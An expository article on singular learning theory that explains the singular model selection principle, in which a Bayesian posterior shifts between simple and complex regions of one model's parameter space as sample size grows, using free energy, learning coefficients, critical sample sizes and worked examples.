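# The singular model selection principle and Bayesian phase transitions

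## Bayesian learning in models with many equivalent parameters

The singular model selection principle describes how Bayesian learning moves between simple and complex solutions within a single statistical model as data accumulate. It belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe began in the late 1990s, which covers neural networks and many other models in which different parameter settings produce identical behaviour. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates it as observations come in. According to the principle, most of that probability can lie in one region of parameter space when data are scarce and in a distant region when data are plentiful. Usually the first region holds simple solutions that fit moderately well, and the later one holds complex solutions that fit better. Most papers call the principle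 internal model selection because it involves the same trade-off between simplicity and fit that statisticians ordinarily consider when comparing separate models, but within one model.

A switch from one region to another is called a Bayesian phase transition, by analogy with the boiling of water. The theorems apply only to Bayesian inference, but neural networks under ordinary training also tend to learn in stages, with the error levelling off and then dropping suddenly. Some researchers conjecture that the same tradeoff explains both.

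### The posterior and the free energy

Suppose n data points x_1, …, x_n come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). A model is a family of distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w, where w is a list of d real numbers. For a neural network, w lists all the weights, and the model gives the probability of each output for a given input. The prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters, fixed before the data arrive.

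The loss measures how badly a parameter fits. On the n samples it is the average negative log-likelihood,

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w),

and L(w) denotes the same average over the true distribution. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses for networks, are both of this kind, up to constants. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the density over parameters in the light of the data:

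p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) / Z_n.

The factor n in the exponent amplifies small differences in loss. If two parameters differ in loss by 0.01, the data multiply the posterior density of the better one, relative to the other, by about 1.1 at n = 10 and by about 22,000 at n = 1,000. Statisticians sometimes also multiply the log-likelihood by a factor β, the inverse temperature. Ordinary Bayesian inference has β = 1, and a smaller β weakens the influence of the data.

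The normalising constant Z_n = ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior. The free energy is minus its logarithm, F_n = −log Z_n. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, shows that the average free energy over datasets equals the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, plus the relative entropy between the true distribution of datasets and the one that the model and prior predict. Relative entropy is a measure of mismatch that is zero only when two distributions agree. So a low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well.

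The same definition works for a region A of parameter space. Restricting the integral to A gives Z_n(A), and the region's free energy is F_n(A) = −log Z_n(A). The share of the posterior that lies in A is Z_n(A)/Z_n = exp(F_n − F_n(A)), so a region with lower free energy has a larger share. For two regions A and B, the ratio of their posterior masses is exp(F_n(B) − F_n(A)), so a free energy gap of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the region with lower free energy. Because the integral adds up weight over volume, a region can have low free energy if it contains a small volume of parameters that fit very well or a large volume that fit fairly well. The theory is mainly about how these two cases compare as n grows.

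### Regular and singular models

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix records how quickly the distribution changes as the parameter w moves in each direction. A model that fails either condition is singular.

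Estimating the mean of a Gaussian of known width is a regular problem. There is one best parameter, and the loss is quadratic around it. As the number of samples n grows, the posterior tightens into a single Gaussian whose width shrinks like 1/√n, so more data only make the estimate more precise.

A simple example of a singular model is a network with two weights in sequence, whose output is a·b·x. If the true output is zero plus noise, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is optimal, so the best parameters form a cross. If the true slope is 1, they form the curve ab = 1. Larger networks have many more ways to change their parameters without changing their output. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the corresponding row of the preceding matrix can change freely because its output has no effect on later layers.

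Some of these freedoms are the same everywhere. In a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through), doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, grants that this alone would be a dull technicality. More importantly, different solutions have different amounts of freedom. Murfet gives a simplified example of a loss function of ten variables. Near its global minimum, the loss looks like a sum of ten squares, so no direction is free. Near another, slightly higher minimum, it looks like a sum of eight squares, which leaves a two-dimensional plane of equally good parameters, so this solution occupies more of the parameter space.

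### Measuring simplicity by volume

To make "more room" exact, let w_0 be a parameter of lowest loss and let V(ε) be the prior volume of all parameters whose loss exceeds L(w_0) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so nearly optimal parameters are plentiful. Singular learning theory uses "simple" in this sense, which is not directly connected to the number of parameters. For m = 1, Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the set of good parameters each time the tolerated error is halved.

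For example, let the excess loss be w² on the interval from −1 to 1, with a uniform prior. The loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval with prior volume ε^(1/2). So λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as in a regular model with one parameter.

If the excess loss is w⁴, it is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so the volume is ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. There is still only one optimum, but the loss is so flat there that its second derivative is zero. At ε = 0.0001, the good parameters fill a tenth of the prior volume, compared with a hundredth for w².

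The cross from the two-weight network has excess loss a²b², up to a constant factor. On the square from −1 to 1 in each weight, the condition a²b² < ε says |ab| < δ, where δ = √ε. In the positive quadrant, b can run up to 1 when a is below δ and up to δ/a otherwise, so the area is δ + δ log(1/δ). Four quadrants and a prior density of 1/4 give

V(ε) = ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent is 1/2 and the logarithm appears to the first power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the volume is about 0.056. A regular bowl a² + b² on the same square has a volume of about 0.00008, roughly 700 times smaller.

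Real losses are usually more complicated, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 reduces them to this form. It guarantees new coordinates u in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers u_j^(2k_j). In these coordinates, the prior times the stretching factor of the coordinate change is a positive function times a product of powers |u_j|^(h_j). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that attain it. For a²b², both ratios equal 1/2, so m = 2. For the bowl a² + b², the substitution a = u, b = uv turns the loss into u² times the positive factor 1 + v², and the area element gains a factor |u|, so k = 1, h = 1 and λ = 1. This matches the general rule that λ = d/2 for a regular model with d parameters, whereas λ can be much smaller in a singular model.

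The learning coefficient enters the free energy through Watanabe's expansion, the central theorem of the field:

F_n = n L_n(w_0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1).

The last term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. A rough argument for the formula is that the posterior multiplies the prior by exp(−n × excess loss), so only parameters with excess loss below about 1/n keep appreciable weight. Their prior volume is V(1/n), roughly n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this volume gives the two middle terms. In a regular model the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion. At n = 1,000 the penalty is about 6.9 for a regular model with two parameters and 3.5 − 1.9, or about 1.5, for the cross. One more sample raises λ log n by about λ/n, which is also, to leading order, the expected error of the Bayesian forecast when the model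 can represent the truth exactly.

The proof requires the loss to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The kinks of ReLU units can violate this condition. The proof also requires the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other to be bounded in terms of the ratio's mean, so that random fluctuations in the data do not outweigh the volume effect. Lau and colleagues note that this second condition holds automatically if some parameter reproduces the true distribution, but that nobody knows how reasonable it is for real data. Under analogous conditions, the expansion also holds within each region, with that region's own loss and coefficient, and the model selection principle follows from this.

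### Boiling water

In physics, a phase is a state of matter, such as liquid water or steam, with uniform properties that survive small changes in outside conditions. At fixed pressure, a substance in equilibrium takes the state with the lowest free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy (with a correction for pressure). Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements the molecules can have. Liquid water has lower energy than steam because its molecules attract one another at close range. Steam has far more possible arrangements because it fills about 1,600 times the volume. At normal pressure, water is liquid below 100 °C because the energy difference outweighs the entropy term, and it becomes steam above 100 °C, where the entropy term is larger. At 100 °C the free energies are equal and both phases can coexist.

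Physicists call such a change a first-order transition. One state replaces another, separate state as the one with the lowest free energy. The minimum free energy varies continuously with temperature, but its slope jumps. When water boils, this jump corresponds to latent heat, the heat that turns water into steam without raising the temperature. In a second-order transition, the state itself changes continuously, as when heated iron gradually loses its magnetism.

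Bayesian learning closely parallels thermodynamics. Loss corresponds to energy, and the logarithm of prior volume corresponds to entropy. Balasubramanian (1997) observed in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on the Space of Probability Distributions* that temperature corresponds to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. Collecting more data is therefore like lowering the temperature, and a posterior that moves from a large region of mediocre fit to a small region of good fit resembles steam condensing.

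Clean water can stay liquid somewhat above 100 °C if no bubble forms to start the boiling. Equilibrium theory predicts which state has the lower free energy, but not how or how soon a system reaches it.

### Gradient descent is a different process

A similar gap separates Bayesian inference from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks. SGD starts from one random parameter setting, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest on a small batch of examples, takes a short step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. It ends with a single parameter setting, whereas Bayesian inference gives a probability for every region of parameter space. Training steps also don't correspond to samples, because SGD can keep training on the same thousand examples while the posterior for those examples stays the same. The posterior's mass can shift to a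 distant region between two sample sizes, while SGD has to move through the parameters in between. Levine cites a derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, so the two are more closely related than these differences suggest, but Watanabe's theorem does not carry over to SGD. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that there is no rigorous justification for the step from the posterior to training. The idea that transitions in the posterior match those in training is a conjecture called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

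### Where the principle came from

Balasubramanian's paper, which circulated as a preprint in 1996, already outlines the idea. It predicts "phase transitions" in inference, among the parameters of one model as well as between models, with simpler and more robust solutions dominant at small n and more accurate ones at large n. But it uses the mathematics of regular models, in which every solution carries the same penalty (d/2) log n, so solutions within one model can differ in simplicity only through terms that do not grow with n. Balasubramanian recognised that degenerate optima needed separate treatment and left worked examples for later.

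Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, supplied the missing term by proving that the free energy of a singular model grows as λ log n − (m−1) log log n. This meant that solutions could differ in a penalty that keeps growing with the data. Section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* sketched how to apply this result to separate regions of one parameter space. Few people outside Watanabe's group followed it up for more than a decade. In 2023, Lau and colleagues carefully defined a local version of the learning coefficient and gave a practical way to estimate it. The same year, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, called the idea "internal model selection", credited it to section 7.6, and tested it on a small network.

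Watanabe's 2024 review derives the jumps by dividing the prior into finitely many pieces and comparing their free energies. It also lists the jumps among the obstacles to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because faults are hard to diagnose in a learning process that jumps.

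## Dividing one network's posterior into phases

The derivation of the principle combines an exact identity, Watanabe's theorem and some approximations.

### Splitting the marginal likelihood

Choose finitely many regions W_1, …, W_K that together fill parameter space. If they do not overlap, the marginal likelihood is the sum of the integrals over the separate regions. Since Z_n(W_α) = exp(−F_n(W_α)), this gives

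F_n = −log Σ_α exp(−F_n(W_α)).

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use this version. Chen and colleagues let the regions overlap at their edges and divide the prior between them, using weights that add up to one at every parameter. Let V_α be the prior mass that region α receives. Dividing the region's part of the prior by V_α gives a proper prior φ̄_α on that region, and

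Z_n(W_α) = V_α ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) φ̄_α(w) dw.

The integral is the marginal likelihood of a smaller model that has only the parameters in W_α. A network with K regions is therefore formally identical to a list of K separate models in which model α has prior probability V_α, and no step so far has used an approximation.

The log-sum-exp approximation then replaces the sum with its largest term. A sum of K positive terms lies between its largest term and K times that term, so F_n is never above the smallest local free energy and at most log K below it. With ten regions, the error is at most log 10 ≈ 2.3 for any n, while the free energies are usually in the hundreds or thousands.

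Watanabe's expansion then applies to each of the smaller models. Let w_α be a parameter of lowest loss in W_α, and let λ_α and m_α be the learning coefficient and multiplicity there. The local free energy formula is

F_n(W_α) = n L_n(w_α) + λ_α log n − (m_α − 1) log log n + O(1),

where the remainder, which includes −log V_α, stays bounded in probability. Chen and colleagues collect everything after λ_α log n into one term c_α and treat it as constant:

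F_n ≈ min over α of [n L_n(w_α) + λ_α log n + c_α].

This is the singular model selection principle in symbols. Most of the posterior lies in the region that attains the minimum, and a different region can attain it when n changes.

### What the three terms measure

The first term is the total misfit of the region's best parameter and grows in proportion to n. The second term is the complexity penalty, which grows much more slowly. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, log n only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. If a region contains several equally good parameters, λ_α is the smallest learning coefficient among them.

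The term c_α is not strictly constant. Between the same two sample sizes log log n rises from 1.5 to 2.2, and the random part of the remainder differs from one dataset to the next. A one-dimensional case shows what the steady part contains. Suppose the excess loss near w_α is a·u², where u is the distance from w_α, and the prior density there is φ(w_α). Leaving out random fluctuations, the Gaussian integral gives

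Z_n(W_α) ≈ exp(−n L(w_α)) φ(w_α) √(π/(na)),

so λ_α = 1/2 and c_α = −log φ(w_α) + ½ log(a/π). Low prior density raises c_α, and so does sharp curvature.

The region's volume V_α cancels. Adding poorly fitting parameters to a region increases V_α but lowers the rescaled density φ̄_α(w_α) by the same factor, so their product remains the original density φ(w_α).

Chen and colleagues estimate differences in c_α from the prior density alone. With a standard normal prior, −log φ(w_α) is half the sum of the squared weights plus a constant shared by all phases. If the squared weights sum to 10 in one solution and 4 in another, the first solution's c_α is 3 higher, which makes it about 20 times less probable, all else being equal. Chen and colleagues concede that the constant terms are not well understood, and their estimate leaves out the curvature that appears in the one-dimensional formula.

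### Posterior odds between two phases

For two phases A and B that do not overlap, the posterior odds follow from the difference in free energy, without the log-sum-exp step:

log (mass of A / mass of B) = F_n(B) − F_n(A) ≈ n (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n + (c_B − c_A).

Suppose A has loss 0.50, λ = 5 and c = 2, while B fits better but is more complex, with loss 0.47, λ = 8 and c = 3. If these two phases hold all the posterior mass, the formula gives the following:

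| n | Advantage of B in fit, 0.03n | Extra penalty of B, 3 log n + 1 | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15.0 | 19.6 | 99% |
| 700 | 21.0 | 20.7 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 0.03% |

Doubling the data moves nearly all the posterior mass from A to B, because the odds depend exponentially on a difference that grows with n.

The table uses the true loss L, whereas the posterior depends on the sample loss L_n. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives the free energy theorem in both forms, with L_n for a single dataset and L for the average over datasets. The difference can be large for a single dataset, because the fit advantage of B is a sum of n random terms and its fluctuations grow like √n. If B nearly reproduces the true distribution, each term has a variance of about twice its mean, or 0.06, and the sum over 700 samples has a standard deviation of about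 6.5. A deviation of that size changes the odds at n = 700 by a factor of several hundred in either direction, so on one dataset the switch could easily come a couple of hundred samples earlier or later than in the table.

### Selection between separate models

Statisticians make a similar comparison when they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose between separate models. They fit each model and choose the one with the lowest n L_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the best-fitting parameter vector and d is the number of parameters. Each parameter adds (1/2) log n, as in Watanabe's expansion for a regular model.

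Liam Carroll's blog post *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* fits polynomials to 61 noisy points from the parabola y = x². The BIC is 63.09 for a straight line, 62.80 for a quadratic, 64.83 for a cubic and more than 87 for a polynomial of degree 15. The quadratic has the lowest BIC, but its lead over the line amounts to odds of only about 1.3 to 1.

The quadratic model contains every straight line, since its x² coefficient can be zero. But the lines take up no volume in its parameter space, and every region around a best-fitting quadratic has the same penalty of (3/2) log n. A line gets its lower penalty only if the statistician sets it up as a separate model. In a singular network, a simple function can correspond to a surface of parameters with a small learning coefficient. Regions of one parameter space can then have different penalties, and computing the posterior compares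 them even if no one has listed them as candidates.

A statistician who compares separate models assigns each a prior probability, often the same one. Within a network, the prior over weights determines each region's prior mass V_α, which plays the same role. The penalty is also harder to obtain for a network, because we can count d in advance but must calculate or estimate λ_α for each solution. A statistician who uses BIC normally keeps one model, but a Bayesian network's predictions average over all phases in proportion to their posterior mass, so two quite different solutions both contribute near a transition.

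*Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies the same decomposition to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The regions surround different machines that solve the same task, and the competing terms are again n times the loss and λ log n.

### Conditions on each region

The local formula is a theorem only if each region satisfies Watanabe's conditions on its own. Chen and colleagues require every region to be closed and bounded, with a boundary defined by analytic equations and inequalities, and to have a parameter of lowest loss in its interior.

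The last requirement excludes minima that exist only because of where the boundary is placed. If the boundary cuts a plain slope so that the excess loss is u for u ≥ 0, the volume with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 wherever the boundary is. Although gradient descent often slows down near saddle points, they also fail the requirement because every region around one contains parameters with lower loss.

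The relative finite variance condition is the exact form of the bound on random fluctuations in Watanabe's theorem. Let f(x,w) be the log-likelihood ratio between w_α and another parameter w in the region. Its mean K(w) is the excess loss of w. The condition requires a constant C such that the mean of f² is at most C·K(w) throughout the region. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, writes the total excess loss on n samples as

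n K(w) − √(n K(w)) ξ_n(w),

where ξ_n is a noise term whose size stays under control if the condition holds. The parameters that matter most to the posterior have n K(w) of about 1. The noise there is also of order 1, so it fits into the bounded remainder. Without the condition, noise can be larger than the λ log n term.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) gives an example of this. The true curve rises from 0 to 1, stays level and falls back to 0. The model is a single sigmoid, a smooth step, which can follow the rise or the fall but not both. Two mirror-image parameters therefore have the same lowest loss but make different predictions. The excess loss between them is zero but the mean of f² is not, so no constant C satisfies the condition. On a given dataset, one of the two usually fits better by an amount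 of order √n. This adds a term −μ√n to the average free energy, which grows faster than the complexity penalty. Nagayasu and Watanabe handle such cases by dividing parameter space so that the condition holds within each part.

Dividing the posterior does not always solve the problem. Watanabe guarantees the condition in only two cases, when a parameter reproduces the true distribution and when there is a single best parameter with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives. A phase that fits less well than another cannot reproduce the true distribution, and if its learning coefficient is low because it is degenerate, its matrix of second derivatives is not positive definite. So neither guarantee covers the simple, poorly fitting phases that are supposed to dominate at small n. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues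 (2026) find the same limitation in a version of the theory for agents that learn from rewards, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. Their condition holds automatically at global minima, under an assumption about the task, but has to be checked at degenerate local minima. They add that the formula holds at every local minimum if the true regret replaces the sample estimate, so the doubt is about sampling noise and not the effect of volume.

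Chen and colleagues call a degenerate solution minimally singular if, in suitable coordinates, the excess loss is a sum of squares in some directions and does not change in the others. The learning coefficient is then half the number of squares, and simpler methods than Watanabe's are enough to derive the formula. Many solutions in their small network are minimally singular.

ReLU networks can violate the theorem's analyticity condition. For example, a network with a single weight w, output ReLU(w·x), positive inputs x and a true output of zero has a loss proportional to w² when w is positive and exactly zero otherwise. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere, so this loss is not analytic at w = 0. The negative weights in any interval around zero all fit perfectly, so the volume of good parameters does not shrink to zero and the learning coefficient would have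 to be 0, which the theorem does not allow. Watanabe relaxes the condition slightly by allowing the excess loss to be an analytic function multiplied by a positive function that is not analytic. Averaging over inputs also smooths out many kinks. Chen and colleagues derived an exact loss formula for their ReLU network and found it analytic around many of the relevant solutions, but not around one family that lies where several pieces of the formula meet.

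### How much freedom there is in drawing the regions

Chen and colleagues say they use the word "phase" rather loosely. The exact borders matter little at large n, because parameters whose excess loss is above some fixed ε contribute only about exp(−nε) to a region's integral, relative to the region's best parameter. Moving a border through such parameters barely changes the free energy, and λ_α is the same for every sufficiently small neighbourhood of w_α.

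A large enough region always has the lowest free energy, because adding parameters to a region can only increase its posterior mass, and a region that contains every good solution has nearly all of it. But comparing a region with a part of itself doesn't show which solutions the posterior favours. Dividing the posterior into regions doesn't change it, and the regions only describe where its mass lies. A region that contained both A and B from the numerical example would hold all the mass throughout, so its mass wouldn't show the transition between them. A useful comparison needs separate regions that each contain one kind of solution. Differences in size between regions that small hardly affect the result, since volume cancels out of c_α.

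Some choices about how to define the phases affect the constant terms in the free energy. Six interchangeable hidden units in a layer can be reordered in 720 ways without changing the network's output. A phase that includes all 720 copies of a solution with six distinct units has a free energy lower by log 720, or about 6.6, than a region around one copy. Both choices are legitimate, but the difference is about as much as 3 log n grows between n = 100 and n = 900. A predicted transition at moderate n therefore depends on how the phases group these copies.

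The posterior mass in each region also has to be concentrated near the assumed solution, w_α. Chen and colleagues defined their regions by geometric features of the weights, then checked that most posterior samples in each region lay close to the expected solution. If most samples had been elsewhere, the loss and learning coefficient at w_α would have been the wrong values to use.

### From the limit to finite samples

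Watanabe's theorem describes the limit as n goes to infinity. If two phases differ in loss, the better-fitting phase holds nearly all the posterior mass in that limit. A simpler, less accurate phase dominates only at finite n, where the theorem puts no numerical bound on the error. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension in the argument and test the prediction by experiment. Elliott and colleagues also treat it as an empirical question and point out that a different prior can delay a transition or remove it.

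A one-dimensional example in Carroll's post shows how much the constant terms can matter. The loss has a steep minimum at w = −1 with no excess loss and a flatter one at w = 1 with an excess loss of 0.1. Numerical integration shows more posterior mass around the flatter minimum until n is about 17. Carroll attributes this to the flatter minimum's lower learning coefficient, 1/4 compared with 1/2. But that 1/4 comes from an earlier version of the example, where both minima have zero excess loss. Raising the flatter minimum by 0.1 gives it a second derivative of about 1.5, so strictly its learning coefficient is 1/2 too.

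The flatter minimum's early advantage comes mainly from c_α. The second derivative is about 46 at the steep minimum and 1.5 at the flatter one, which gives the flatter one a free energy advantage of ½ log(46/1.5), or about 1.7. A loss difference of 0.1 per sample cancels this after about 17 samples. So the posterior can switch from a flatter, less accurate solution to a sharper, more accurate one even when their learning coefficients are equal.

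## The sample size at which the posterior switches

In the numerical example with phases A and B, most of the posterior mass moved from A to B near 700 samples. The exact point follows from setting the two local free energies equal. Let ΔL be the loss of B minus the loss of A, and define Δλ and Δc in the same way. The gap between the free energies is then

F_n(B) − F_n(A) ≈ nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc.

A holds more mass than B when the gap is positive and less when it is negative. The critical sample size n_cr is the n at which the gap is zero, treating n as continuous. For ΔL = −0.03, Δλ = 3 and Δc = 1, n_cr is about 686.

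When the two constant terms are equal, the condition simplifies to

n / log n = −Δλ/ΔL.

The right-hand side, r, is B's extra complexity divided by how much lower its loss is, and equals 100 in the example. No elementary formula gives n, but starting at n = r and repeatedly replacing n with r log n converges quickly, giving 100, 461, 613, 642, 646 and finally 647. Since log n changes slowly, n_cr is roughly proportional to r. Halving the loss difference in the example raises n_cr from 647 to about 1,457. Elliott and colleagues obtain the same equation for reward-learning agents, where n is the number of recorded episodes.

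Chen and colleagues rank all phases by free energy and call any swap in rank between two phases a local transition. The transition is global if it changes which phase ranks first and so holds the most posterior mass. Only global transitions noticeably change where the posterior lies, because other swaps can occur between phases that both hold almost no posterior mass.

### When a switch exists, and in which direction

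As n increases from 1, n/log n falls from infinity to its minimum of e ≈ 2.7 at n = e, then rises. If r is below e, the equation has no solution, and B leads at every sample size because its advantage in loss is too large for the complexity penalty to offset. If r is above e, there are two solutions. For r = 100 they are 647 and 1.01.

The solution at 1.01 is an artefact. It suggests that B leads below n = 1.01, A leads from there to 647, and B leads again afterwards. But the formula comes from an expansion for large n and is unreliable near n = 1, where log n is zero and the complexity penalty vanishes. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only n > 3, where n/log n increases and the solution is unique.

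Unequal constants complicate this. For ΔL < 0 and Δλ > 0, A's lead grows until n = r and shrinks afterwards. At its peak the gap is

Δλ (log r − 1) + Δc,

which is 11.8 in the example. If the peak is negative, A never leads and there is no switch. This would happen in the example if B's constant were more than 10.8 below A's. If it were 8 below, the two solutions would be about 17 and 305. The smaller one is no longer absurd on its face, but 17 samples are very few for a phase whose learning coefficient is 8, the value for a regular model with 16 parameters.

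In the same equation, the term nΔL outweighs the others at large n, so the last switch between two phases always goes to the one with lower loss. If that phase also had the lower learning coefficient λ and the constants were equal, it would have held more posterior mass from the beginning, and no switch would occur. With equal constants, therefore, the posterior can only switch to a phase with lower loss and higher λ.

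The constant terms in the free energy allow exceptions. A solution with both lower loss and lower λ can have less posterior mass at small sample sizes if the prior density there is very low, for instance because its weights are large. When the posterior later switches to that solution, loss and complexity both fall. Phases with exactly equal loss follow different rules, since the leading terms cancel.

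### Two wells in one dimension

We can test the formula's accuracy on a case with exact integrals. Suppose parameter space is two separate intervals, each of length 2, with the same uniform prior density on both. Let w be the distance from the centre of an interval. The excess loss is w² in one interval, which has λ = 1/2, and 0.01 + w⁴ in the other, which has λ = 1/4. The quartic well is flatter at the bottom but fits slightly worse. As before, suppose the sample loss equals the true loss.

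Moving from the quartic to the quadratic well gives ΔL = −0.01 and Δλ = 1/4, so r = 25. The solution of n/log n = 25 is about 120.

Apart from tails of relative size around exp(−n), the integrals over the wells are

- quadratic: √(π/n) ≈ 1.772 n^(−1/2)
- quartic: 1.813 n^(−1/4) exp(−0.01n).

The number 1.813 is 2Γ(5/4), where Γ is the gamma function. Taking logarithms gives Δc = log(1.813/1.772) ≈ 0.023, and the two integrals are equal at n ≈ 122. The formula without constants is off by only two samples.

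This accuracy is partly luck, because 1.772 and 1.813 are nearly equal. If 16w⁴ replaces w⁴ in the quartic well, the learning coefficient is still 1/4 and the loss at the bottom is still 0.01, so the formula without constants still gives 120. But the well becomes half as wide at every height, which halves its integral and lowers Δc by log 2, to −0.67. The peak of the gap, 0.25 (log 25 − 1) + Δc, becomes −0.12, so the quadratic well holds more mass at every n and there is no transition. Halving the prior density in the original quartic well would have the same effect, while doubling it would delay the switch from 122 to about 205.

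The small solution of the equation, near n = 1, also fails this test. In the original example, the exact integrals, which include the finite ends of the intervals, give the quartic well more mass at every n from just above zero to 122, so the posterior does not switch near n = 1.

### How sharp the switch is

For a fixed model the mass in each phase varies smoothly with n, and Chen and colleagues accordingly draw their predictions as smooth curves. In the two-well example the quartic well has these shares:

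| n | Share of the quartic well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 25 | 64% |
| 60 | 61% |
| 122 | 50% |
| 250 | 25% |
| 500 | 3% |

The posterior shifts too gradually in this case for "jump" to be a good description. The simpler solution never holds more than 64% of the posterior mass, and its share doesn't fall to 10% until about 370 samples, three times the critical size.

The width of a crossover depends on how fast the log odds change. The log odds of B over A are minus the free energy gap, and their slope with respect to log n is −nΔL − Δλ. At the critical sample size −nΔL equals Δλ log n_cr + Δc, so the slope there is

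s = Δλ (log n_cr − 1) + Δc.

B's share rises from 10% to 90% as the log odds go from −2.2 to 2.2. If the slope s is treated as constant over this range, the crossover spans about 4.4/s in log n. For phases A and B, s is 17.6, so the crossover spans 0.25 in log n, or from roughly 605 to 780 samples. For the two wells, s is only 0.97, and the same formula gives a crossover over which n grows by a factor of about 90. That range is far too wide to treat the slope as constant, and it confirms that there is no sharp switch.

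So a large difference in learning coefficient makes the transition sharp. If two phases of a large network differed in λ by 100 and the posterior switched between them at a million samples, the crossover would span about 0.3% of that number. A large n_cr alone sharpens the transition much less, since s grows only with log n_cr. A true discontinuity requires a limit in which the model grows, as in the statistical physics of large networks.

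Lee and colleagues write the posterior near a switch as a mixture of two distributions, one concentrated in each phase, with weights that add up to nearly one. As n grows, the weights change while each component stays near its own solution, and the parameters in between never hold much mass. So even when the crossover is gradual, the posterior does not move gradually through parameter space. They classify the transition as first-order, like boiling, because the two phases coexist.

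### Prediction error at the switch

The generalisation loss of a Bayesian network is the expected negative log-likelihood of its averaged prediction on new data. Under the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, this loss is about L + λ/n on average for a single phase.

Setting this expression equal for A and B gives n = −Δλ/ΔL = r. The two phases therefore predict equally well at n = r = 100, but the posterior does not switch until n = 686. Between these sample sizes, B alone would predict better than A, but A still holds most of the posterior mass. The same happens in the two-well example between 25 and 122 samples.

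The delay occurs because free energy is cumulative. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities assigned to each observation given the earlier ones, so F_n is the sum of all prediction losses so far. Up to n = r, A predicts better, so its advantage in free energy grows. After that B predicts better, but the free energies become equal only once B has offset this whole advantage. A's advantage is largest at n = r for any value of Δc. With equal constants, the delay is a factor of n_cr/r = log n_cr.

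van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon and illustrate it with Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model predicts each character from the previous character, and the other uses the previous two. The simpler model predicts better for about the first 100,000 characters and gains a lead of around 40,000 bits. Bayesian averaging starts to follow the richer model only at about 310,000. The delay is a factor of three, whereas log n_cr would be nearly 13, so the formula with equal constants is a poor guide to its length here. The richer model has a separate set of probabilities for every pair of characters, and many pairs are rare, which probably keeps it far from the large-n regime.

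These are two separate models, but the same delay occurs between regions of one parameter space. Van Erven and colleagues remove most of the delay by placing a prior on sequences of models, so that one model can be best early and another later. An ordinary posterior over parameters does not include such sequences.

The expected generalisation loss drops when the posterior switches. For A and B, it falls from 0.50 + 5/686 ≈ 0.507 to 0.47 + 8/686 ≈ 0.482. Within the crossover, it is approximately the average of the two phases' values, weighted by their shares of the posterior. With equal constants, the total drop is the loss difference times (1 − 1/log n_cr), which is about 85% of the difference at n_cr = 647. In the two-well example, the excess loss falls from 0.0120 to 0.0041, but over a much wider range of n.

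Watanabe states in the 2024 review that the region that minimises free energy need not minimise generalisation error. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) adds that the constant term of the free energy has no effect on generalisation loss. Doubling the prior density in the quartic well delays the posterior's switch from 122 to 205 samples, but the two wells still have equal generalisation error at 25 samples. A change in the prior can thus widen the range of sample sizes over which the posterior is concentrated on the worse predictor.

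### More than two phases

With many phases and equal constants, a simple geometric rule picks out the ones that ever lead. Divide every free energy by log n, which does not change their order, and write t for n/log n. The leading phase is the one that minimises

tL + λ.

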